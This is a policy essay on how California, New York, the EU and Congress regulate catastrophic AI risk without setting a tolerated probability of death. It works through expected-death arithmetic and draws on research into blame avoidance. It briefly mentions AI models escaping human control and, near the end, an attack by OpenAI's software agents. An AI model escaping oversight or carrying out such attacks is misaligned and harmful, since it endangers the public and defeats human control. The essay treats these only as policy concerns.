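SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes human control, or acts without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime.

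The word "material" is the only indication of how likely such an event must be to qualify, and the definitions don't explain it, so a developer cannot tell whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is high enough.

SB 53 sets a loose kind of tolerance by exempting the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reports that an expert group convened by the governor had recommended concentrating on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. This approach takes the existing level of danger as given without anyone having to specify it.

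New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a higher threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws require large developers to publish how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A new state office will be able to write rules under the act, so New York could still adopt a tolerated probability without another vote in the legislature.

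Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws. The federal bill would override parts of all three.

### A 1 per cent chance of killing 50 people

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a frontier model. Its safety team estimates a 1 per cent chance that the model will help somebody carry out a chemical attack that kills 50 people:

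50 deaths × 1/100 = 0.5 expected deaths

Read literally, SB 53 doesn't cover 50 deaths, because the definition requires death or serious injury for *more than* 50 people. A chemical attack that killed 50 would almost certainly injure others, so this example assumes that it qualifies. It also assumes that the company, which has to judge whether a 1 per cent risk is "material", decides that it is.

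The company must already have published a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to explain the capability thresholds the company uses to recognise a dangerous model, which might include being able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The company doesn't have to set a limit on the probability that anyone will die.

Next, the framework must describe how the company applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release. Suppose the safeguards have already reduced the risk from 3 per cent to 1. SB 53 lets the company decide whether 1 per cent is low enough. It could release the model or wait until the risk fell to 1 in 10,000. Britain's nuclear regulator treats accidents that kill 100 or more people as unacceptable if they are more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. That limit is a thousandth of the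 1 per cent risk in this example, though the 1 per cent estimate has no time period and the attack would kill half as many people.

When the company releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially misleading statements, but it may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The law does not require the summaries to include the 1 per cent figure. If the company uses the model only internally, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps it confidential. An employee who thinks the danger is specific and substantial can report it to the state's attorney general, and the law protects her from retaliation.

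If the attack happens, the company must report it within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a late report, a misleading statement or a breach of the framework. SB 53 sets no penalty for the deaths, though the victims' families could sue under other laws.

Developers therefore have a reason not to adopt a numerical risk limit voluntarily. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer had promised never to release a model with a risk above 0.1 per cent, releasing one at 1 per cent would break the law. A rival that had made no such promise could legally release an identical model. The developer could avoid this by loosening its framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Viscusi's mock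 jurors created a similar incentive when they punished carmakers more severely for having done a cost-benefit analysis.

### "Unreasonable" and "acceptable"

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the legislature passed in 2024, would have let people outside the company judge the risk. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Its definition of critical harm included "mass casualties" but gave no number. A new state board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and the attorney general could have sued developers.

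A court might well have arrived at a price per life. American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula by Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. With a value of $10 million per statistical life, the 1 per cent risk comes to:

0.5 expected deaths × $10 million = $5 million

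On this reasoning, releasing the model without a $4 million safeguard that removed the risk would be unreasonable, but omitting a $6 million one might not be. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but a judge or jury would still have decided how much risk was too much, which no one outside the company does under SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban on releasing models that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the New York governor's amendments removed it. The laws eventually enacted in both states define the catastrophe but have no general rule against creating an unreasonable risk of one.

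Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment. Once that part of the Act applies, providers will have to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The EU kept the word "acceptable" from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and Article 9 does not define it. The provider judges this first, as part of its own risk management, though regulators can challenge the result.

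The most capable general-purpose models come under different articles, which require their developers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as large-scale threats to public health or security. Those articles don't specify how much systemic risk may remain.

### Limits that developers write themselves

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must state its criteria for each systemic risk in advance and justify them. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the company must not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

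This is stricter than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards. But under the code, companies should define their criteria mainly by what a model can do. They may add risk estimates and may express them in words. A signatory can therefore comply without stating a probability.

Large developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. SB 53's opening findings describe the practice as an industry norm that not every company follows consistently. The law mostly made that norm compulsory, including the practice of developers setting their own limits.

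AI companies' frameworks from 2025 contain some numbers, but no tolerated probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 50 deaths in the SB 53 example would fall far below that threshold. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and gave the final decision to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left a "corporate governance body" to decide whether the safety case for releasing a dangerous model was adequate.

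xAI came closer to a numerical limit in August 2025. Its framework said that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as questions about making biological weapons. This is a kind of exposure limit, so to convert it into expected deaths, someone would have to estimate how many people ask such questions, how many of them mean harm, and how many of those could succeed with the answer.

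None of these three frameworks describes asking the public what chance of a catastrophe it would accept. Developers have consulted the public about other matters. In 2023, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot's behaviour by voting on statements about how it should treat and answer people. A similar exercise could cover tolerable risk, though participants would first need a credible estimate of that risk.

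### California's voluntary verifiers

In September 2026 California created a role for outside experts. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to *SB 813* (2026), a page with the text of the law on the legislative tracker GovBuddy. The law requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives.

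SB 813 doesn't set how much risk a verifier may accept. Applicants to become verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether they are competent and free from conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to determine whether a verifier's plan ensured "acceptable" mitigation of risk, according to slides by AI Among Humans, a reading group. The commission was still in the bill in January 2026, when the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses described it to senators in *SB 813* (2026). The final law contains neither the commission nor the phrase about acceptable mitigation. New York's RAISE Act also lost its adjective for tolerable risk before it reached its final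 form.

The final text also requires the agency to announce prominently that publishing its criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. If a verified model later causes deaths, officials can say that they approved the auditor's qualifications, not the model. Judges and juries may still treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

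### The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and deaths

The most explicit attempt to say what risk is acceptable is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Like SB 53, it defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

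This is a cost-benefit test with no price per life. Suppose a verifier uses $10 million per expected death. The model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 50 people then needs anticipated benefits of just over $5 million to pass. Any commercially successful frontier model would clear that easily. The tolerated number of deaths also rises with the model's usefulness:

$100 billion of benefits ÷ $10 million per death = 10,000 expected deaths

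A model worth $100 billion could therefore pass with a 1 per cent chance of killing almost a million people. A verifier could avoid this result by giving extra weight to large disasters, but the definition doesn't require that. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so profits for the developer's shareholders might outweigh a danger to people who never use the model.

Britain's nuclear rules are stricter because they cap a plant's risk regardless of its benefits and still require reasonably practicable safeguards below the cap. The FRONTIER Act's definition requires only that the benefits exceed the remaining risk, so a very useful model could pass even if its developer had skipped a cheap safeguard that would have saved many lives.

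Only very large developers would have to meet the test, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. Each would have to hire a verification organization licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would propose its own metrics, assess the company's safeguards, and report at least every six months. The under secretary could license a verifier only after finding its plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation.

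After a disaster, blame could pass from Congress, which wrote the test, to the under secretary who approved the method, the verifier that applied it, or the developer that built the model. A legislator could fairly say that she had voted for a rule under which benefits must exceed risks. Under the bill, a verifier normally loses its licence if the models it approves turn out to have unacceptable safeguards, but it can keep the licence by showing that it warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix.

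The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and gives no probability. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

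A 1 per cent chance of an attack within the next five years would probably not count as imminent. In that case, a verifier could find a model's safeguards unacceptable while the Secretary still lacked the power to stop its release. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and was the source of California's SB 813, wants Congress to give the government tools to act earlier.

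The bill has not yet had a committee hearing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hopes for one in November and thinks the bill could be part of a larger package ready for a floor vote in December. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants government reviewers to examine the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. That would return the decision to an agency, as in most other industries, but would not by itself set a tolerated probability.

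### A duty of care and a ban

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies would have to design advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government might be able to block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

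Three days later, Reuters reported that it could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The senators may not have decided. If they leave the word undefined, judges would have to decide case by case whether a 1 per cent risk was reasonable, much as they would have under SB 1047.

Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the worst threats "without in any way harming" America's position in the AI race. He may be right about some safeguards, such as better security for a model's files, but his general claim denies that there is a tradeoff. In Tetlock's study of explanations, that approach hurt politicians least with their own side. It also lets a senator avoid saying how much risk the country should accept to stay ahead.

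By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. They had not formally introduced the bill by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

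Like Vision Zero, Sweden's goal of no road deaths, a ban lets legislators take a position on a deadly risk without accepting any deaths. Unlike Vision Zero's, its costs would be immediate and obvious, because companies would have to stop work they have already paid for. The ban would also leave open how much risk to accept from weaker systems. The model in the SB 53 example might help with a chemical attack but fall far short of human performance in most other fields, in which case the summary's definition would not cover it.

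Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down advanced systems. A working switch could reduce deaths in an accident, but the developer or the government would still have to decide how much danger justified using it.

### Explanations for the missing number

Industry pressure is the best-documented influence on these laws. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed public access to assessments of internally used models. Several business groups opposed the bill or demanded amendments, while Anthropic supported it.

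The requirements in New York's law also became lighter after pressure from technology companies, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final act lacks the outside audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Lobbying is a better explanation for the missing audits than for the missing tolerated probability. None of the changes that the California committee lists removed such a probability, so there was apparently none to lobby against. Companies might have fought one if a legislator had proposed it. But some could have welcomed it, because a developer would know when it had done enough under a limit of 1 in 10,000, and it can't know that under a standard of "unreasonable" risk.

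Politicians and advocates more often say they avoid fixed rules because methods of measurement are immature. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and warned that the bill could create a false sense of security. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Both have a point, because Dutch engineers had long records of water levels, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A developer's estimate of a 1 per cent risk might be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

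But the same difficulty affects the tests legislators have chosen. A verifier cannot tell whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Congress could state the tolerated probability and let verifiers develop ways to estimate a model's actual risk, much as the Dutch parliament set the tolerated risk of death and left the calculations to engineers. Poor measurement is a better argument against relying on a number alone than against stating how much risk the country would accept if someone could measure it.

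Legislators could also have required each developer to publish the highest probability of catastrophe it would tolerate, without choosing a number or approving a method of measurement themselves. SB 53 already makes companies explain their thresholds, so this requirement would have been a short addition. Blame avoidance doesn't readily explain why legislators left it out, because any anger at the published numbers would have fallen mainly on the companies. Industry resistance might explain it, or perhaps nobody suggested it.

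Technical ignorance is the weakest explanation for leaving out a tolerated probability. Legislators wrote "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" into law, which is much harder for most people to understand than "one in 10,000". Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and his bill has no tolerated probability either.

Copying also explains part of the pattern. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk repeats much of SB 53's almost word for word, and New York amended its law to resemble California's. The lack of a tolerated probability in all three texts is therefore closer to one drafting decision than to three separate refusals to set one. After California defined how large a catastrophe must be but not how probable it may be, other drafters could borrow the definition without reconsidering that choice.

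The choice of numbers in these laws and bills is consistent with blame avoidance. Legislators specified the size of the disaster, the computing power, the revenue and the deadline for reports, all without stating that any deaths are acceptable. The disclaimer in SB 813 and Thune's denial of a tradeoff are also consistent with blame avoidance. But this evidence is circumstantial, since agencies often publish disclaimers for ordinary legal reasons, and none of these records shows a legislator rejecting a tolerated probability for fear of voters.

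The removal of "unreasonable risk" is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a legislature that cared only about escaping blame should have kept the phrase. If a model kills 60 people, a legislator who voted to prohibit unreasonable risks can say that the company broke the law, while one who voted for SB 53 may only be able to say that the company had to publish a framework.

California's legislature passed the ban on unreasonable risk in 2024 and New York's did so in 2025, but the governor stopped it in each state. The legislators behaved roughly as the theory predicts: they promised protection and left courts and officials to decide how many deaths the wording allowed. The laws that were enacted are vaguer because the governors, who were under pressure from companies and had doubts about the science, would not accept even the word "unreasonable".

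## How the scale and uncertainty of AI catastrophe affect the incentive to avoid a vote

Suppose Congress did put a tolerated probability into an AI law, and chose a one-in-a-million chance per year that AI kills everyone on Earth. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the limit would allow:

8,200,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 per year = 8,200 expected deaths per year

This is a strict limit for any one person. It equals the risk below which Britain's nuclear inspectors stop pressing for improvements, and it is about a fortieth of the average risk of dying in Dutch traffic. But an opponent could accurately say that the bill's author had accepted 8,200 expected deaths a year, or a chance of killing every child in her district.

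A stricter limit would not protect the legislator much. To reduce expected deaths to one a year, she would have to set the limit at about 1 in 8.2 billion, which no developer could show it had met. Even then, she would have voted to accept some chance of human extinction.

She could reduce the total to 340 expected deaths by counting only Americans, much as Britain's nuclear regulator counts only deaths in the United Kingdom. At $10 million per statistical life, removing the risk would then be worth up to $3.4 billion a year, compared with up to $82 billion if she counted everyone.

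The scale of the risk also makes a vote on it easier for a legislator to defend. Extinction would kill her and her family along with everyone else, so no group could complain, as older Americans did in 2003, that officials had valued its members' lives less than other people's.

### Whether expected deaths are the right measure

A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 82 million people also comes to 8,200 expected deaths a year, but 99 per cent of humanity would survive. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) notes that some researchers consider extinction far worse than even a disaster that killed most people, because survivors might recover, while extinction would destroy humanity's entire future. The paper finds this view at least plausible, but analyses the two dangers together because policies that reduce one generally reduce the other.

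A count of expected deaths leaves out people who would never be born because of a catastrophe. Including them would justify tolerating only a much lower probability of catastrophe, but they cannot vote for the legislator who protects them.

The average is also harder to interpret. Voters can compare each year's road deaths with the expected number, but extinction can happen only once, so no one would ever see 8,200 deaths a year. A legislator can still use the average to compare policies.

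Another difficulty is that the AI statutes define catastrophe as starting just above 50 deaths or serious injuries, and an event that killed everyone would be about 160 million times larger. If Congress applied a one-in-a-million limit to the whole range, an AI incident with 51 deaths would face a limit ten times stricter than Britain's upper limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people. Yet the law would still allow a risk of extinction equivalent to 8,200 expected deaths. A sensible law would set lower probability limits for larger disasters, so members would have to vote on several numbers.

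### Two years in office

Now suppose that the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the true risk is exactly that high. The chance that a two-year term in the House of Representatives passes without a catastrophe is:

(1 − 1/10,000)² ≈ 99.98%

For a senator's six-year term the chance is 99.94 per cent, and for a thirty-year career it is 99.7 per cent.

Most of the political risk therefore comes from stating the number. If, for example, voting for it raised a member's chance of losing the next election by 2 percentage points, the chance of a catastrophe that was certain to end her career would add only 0.02 points, a hundred times less. The two risks would be about equal if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100.

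The low probability of a catastrophe can also make a vote easier for a legislator, because she will probably never have to explain a death. Her political risk is greatest at the first election after the vote, so a member who is retiring or has a safe seat could accept it.

Extinction would leave no voters to assign blame. Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that lawsuits have the same problem, since nobody could sue over human extinction. He adds that even a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible, so it has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be higher. The limit on a legislator's punishment is lower still, because voters can only take away her seat, whether 60 people die or 60 million.

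A legislator therefore has more reason to worry about a small disaster than a catastrophic one, because survivors, reporters and an opposition party would be left to blame her. Weil wants courts to treat small disasters as "warning shots" and make developers pay extra damages for the larger catastrophe they risked. He estimates that if there were 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there were only 10, damages would probably not be enough to deter the most extreme risks. Voters could also treat a small AI disaster as evidence that their representatives had tolerated a larger danger, but only if small disasters come first.

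A strict limit might help the legislator who wrote it after a small disaster. Suppose the law limits the yearly chance of an AI attack with more than 50 deaths to 1 in 10,000, and such an attack happens within two years. If developers had kept to the limit, the chance of an attack in that time would have been at most about 1 in 5,000. The legislator could therefore plausibly say that a company had broken her rule. It would be harder for her to say this if she had written a looser limit.

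Politicians also get another chance to win voters' approval after a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied American elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded much more strongly to what officials did about it. A legislator may reasonably expect voters to judge her more by the response to a disaster than by a limit she set years earlier.

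### Votes for relief and for prevention

The best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from American natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in each county with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for the national result in each election.

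Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 over the long term.

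The government's spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculate that if the government had spent one more dollar per person on preparedness around the 2000 election, or $291 million in total, the public would have gained about $4 billion. The true gain might be smaller, because the government probably carries out the most urgent projects first.

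Short memories don't seem to explain the pattern. Relief from the year before an election won about as many votes as relief from the previous three years. Voters ignored even the largest preparedness projects, and those that a president started and finished within one term. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward prevention that paid them personally.

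*Learning about voter rationality* (2023) recounts a long debate among political scientists over whether voters are informed and rational enough to judge their governments. Sensible voters could still produce the disaster results, because a farmer can see a relief cheque, but a family whose house stays dry may never learn that a new drain saved it.

Voters would find a limit on AI risk even harder to notice, because it sends nobody money and, if it works, no catastrophe occurs. The study covered presidents and public spending, so it can't show how many votes a member of Congress would gain from a safety limit, but the number is probably small. Its results also don't suggest that voters punish prevention. The danger to a legislator comes from stating how many deaths she will tolerate, which she never has to do when she votes for a flood-protection grant.

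Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who has worked on environmental policy at the White House, calls the neglect of rare extreme risks "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can learn from the damage and agree on limits. Societies cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* attributes the neglect of such risks to three causes: people underrate dangers they can't recall an example of, they become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and the threat of punishment deters too little.

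The public often worries more than experts do about dangers that people have experienced, but Wiener thinks the reverse is true of rare catastrophes. If he is right, voters will give a legislator little credit for limiting AI risk, but they may also be too inattentive to punish her. An opponent could end this indifference by publicising the figure of 8,200 deaths, which is much easier to picture than the failure of a system that doesn't exist yet.

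Expert warnings may not change voters' minds. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group of people who each add to a shared harm and hear from an expert whose claims they cannot check. The expert cares only about everyone's welfare. If the group is large or the damage is mild, people ignore the advice and act on what they already believed. One plausible reason is that people know such an expert would be tempted to exaggerate to make them cut back.

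Because extinction is so severe and few companies train frontier models, experts may find it easier to influence those companies than to influence millions of drivers over climate change. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that public warning, a legislator would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster.

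### Known and unknown odds

A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys. The economist Frank Knight called this risk. He used the word uncertainty for situations in which nobody can calculate the odds, which some decision theorists now call "deep uncertainty". John Maynard Keynes's examples were a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

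AI catastrophe is much closer to Keynes's examples than to roulette. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) observes that catastrophes tend to be rare and that their sizes tend to follow "fat-tailed" distributions, in which the worst event may be far larger than the others. Experience alone could never show that the risk was below a strict limit in time to be useful. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, with unchanged technology. A record without extinction is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction.

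Without a record of past AI catastrophes, regulators have to rely on expert judgement, and the method they use to combine experts' estimates can decide whether a model is allowed. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and three equally respected experts put a model's annual risk at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The middle estimate is well under the limit, but the average is about 1 in 300, more than thirty times the limit, almost entirely because of the most pessimistic expert.

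Some economists conclude that nobody should use probabilities for such dangers. Phillips-Robins quotes John Kay and Mervyn King, who think people can discuss pandemics, nuclear war or "our subjection to robots" only through stories. He rejects this view with Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned probabilities even when they refuse to state any. For example, someone who says nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but still takes the subway to work, must think the chance is small.

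The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't give a regulator a specific risk limit. A passenger who takes the subway considers the risk low enough, but that could mean 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million. Likewise, a legislature that permits a new AI model has treated the risk as tolerable without setting a limit that an engineer could test against. Deep uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to claim that the legislature is making no judgement, though it is a better reason to doubt any precise estimate.

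Legislators have a sound reason to delegate the risk estimate, because experts will revise it as models change and an agency can respond faster than Congress. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use a tolerated level of risk mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, rather than as a strict rule for each release. They also warn that a risk limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

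A fixed number could also fail to account for the harm caution can do. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, argues that when nobody knows the odds, decision-makers should compare the worst outcome of releasing a system with the worst outcome of withholding it, including the benefits people would lose. On this view, someone has to judge when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, which is hard to settle in advance by statute.

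Legislators are using uncertainty as an excuse when they cite it to avoid choices that need no expertise. They could tell the agency whether to use the middle estimate, the average or the estimate of the most pessimistic credible expert. In the example above, whether the model passes depends on that choice. Koessler and colleagues say that any limit involves value judgements about how to treat uncertainty and how to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit, but also call for a discussion of how much risk society will accept.

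Delegating the decision to an agency may not settle how much risk is acceptable either. According to Phillips-Robins, as of 2022 no public regulatory cost-benefit analysis had tried to value rules on hostile or misaligned general AI, and the Supreme Court had let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. If neither Congress nor the agency decides how much risk is acceptable, companies will decide each time they release a model.

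### Lives against lives

Supporters of rapid AI development can avoid comparing lives with money by pointing to the people AI might save. Suppose AI research prevented 100,000 deaths from disease every year. The yearly chance of extinction at which expected deaths would equal lives saved is:

100,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1/82,000

Under a limit of one in a million, AI would save about twelve people for each expected death. A legislator could present this as a tragic tradeoff, and the hospital experiment suggests that people respect long deliberation over such a choice, so public hearings might do her less harm. Insisting on zero risk might also mean losing cures, and Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic expect people to defer less to sacred values when doing so means giving up more.

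The comparison depends on whether the cures require a system that risks extinction. If a narrower medical system could save the same 100,000 people without that risk, saving them would not justify building the more dangerous one. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would also consider a 1 in 82,000 risk of extinction far too high.

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994), people playing drug regulators wanted to delay a decision even when the drug would save some patients and kill others. The drug was already banned, so delay kept a useful drug off the market. American AI companies don't need a licence to release a model, so inaction allows releases to continue. A strict limit would be the change, and its victims would include patients who had to wait longer for a treatment. The reluctance that kept the drug off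 the market would therefore tend to block the limit.

Legislators can also use military rivalry to weigh lives against lives. Weil reports a warning that obstacles to innovation would weaken the United States in its competition with China. If losing that competition might lead to war, a legislator can say she is choosing between two dangers to Americans. The argument is legitimate in principle, and Wiener cautions that badly chosen precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely. An American limit would also not bind Chinese developers, so the world could face a higher risk than the one Congress voted for.

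Arguments about curing disease and competing with China make it easier for a legislator to vote for AI, but they give her little reason to state how much risk she would tolerate. She can vote against restrictions and talk about cancer or national security without saying what chance of catastrophe she accepts in return. If she does give a number, her opponents can ask why a cure for cancer needs a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

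### Blame for doing nothing

A legislature that sets no limit still accepts a risk. Phillips-Robins compares policymakers to a pedestrian at a crossing, who can walk or wait but cannot avoid choosing. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 without a law, and a bill would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The bill would cut expected deaths from 8.2 million a year to 820,000. If legislators refuse to pass it because they find 820,000 expected deaths a year unacceptable, the figure stays at 8.2 million.

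Voters may still blame the bill's author more. People tend to judge harm from someone's action as worse than the same harm from a failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of wrongness or blame for harmful action would be higher than about two-thirds of the ratings for equally harmful inaction.

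The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions themselves, so a legislator may have trouble getting voters to see her side. But the individual studies disagreed, and the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests also suggested that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results, so the real effect may be smaller. The studies did not measure how voters would divide blame for an AI disaster.

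Inaction by a legislature is also harder to trace than inaction by one person. If the House never considers a limit, all 435 members share the responsibility, and each can say that no bill came to a vote. A committee chair who blocked a bill would have a weaker defence, if voters learned of it.

Published estimates could make inaction riskier for politicians. Phillips-Robins proposes an executive order that would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work, with expert estimates of probability and recommendations to Congress. If a report put the current risk at 1 in 1,000, an opponent could quote that figure against a member of Congress who had ignored it, just as an opponent could attack the sponsor of a bill that allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000.

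A legislator who wanted to expose her colleagues' inaction could propose an amendment that sets a tolerated probability of catastrophe. If she obtained a recorded vote, each member would have to accept or reject the number publicly. Rejecting it would still be politically safer for most of them. Members who voted no could say they would never accept any chance of human extinction, even if their votes left the country facing a higher chance than the amendment would have allowed.

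## Public pressure in 2026 and proposals for a publicly set AI risk number

A legislator who refuses to accept any stated chance of extinction is politically safest if voters never hear how high that chance might be. In 2026, voters often heard estimates from people who build the most advanced AI systems. An attack by OpenAI's software agents and an election in which AI was a major issue also put pressure on Congress to act, though not necessarily to set a number for acceptable risk.

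### The odds that developers have stated

The latest round of warnings began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

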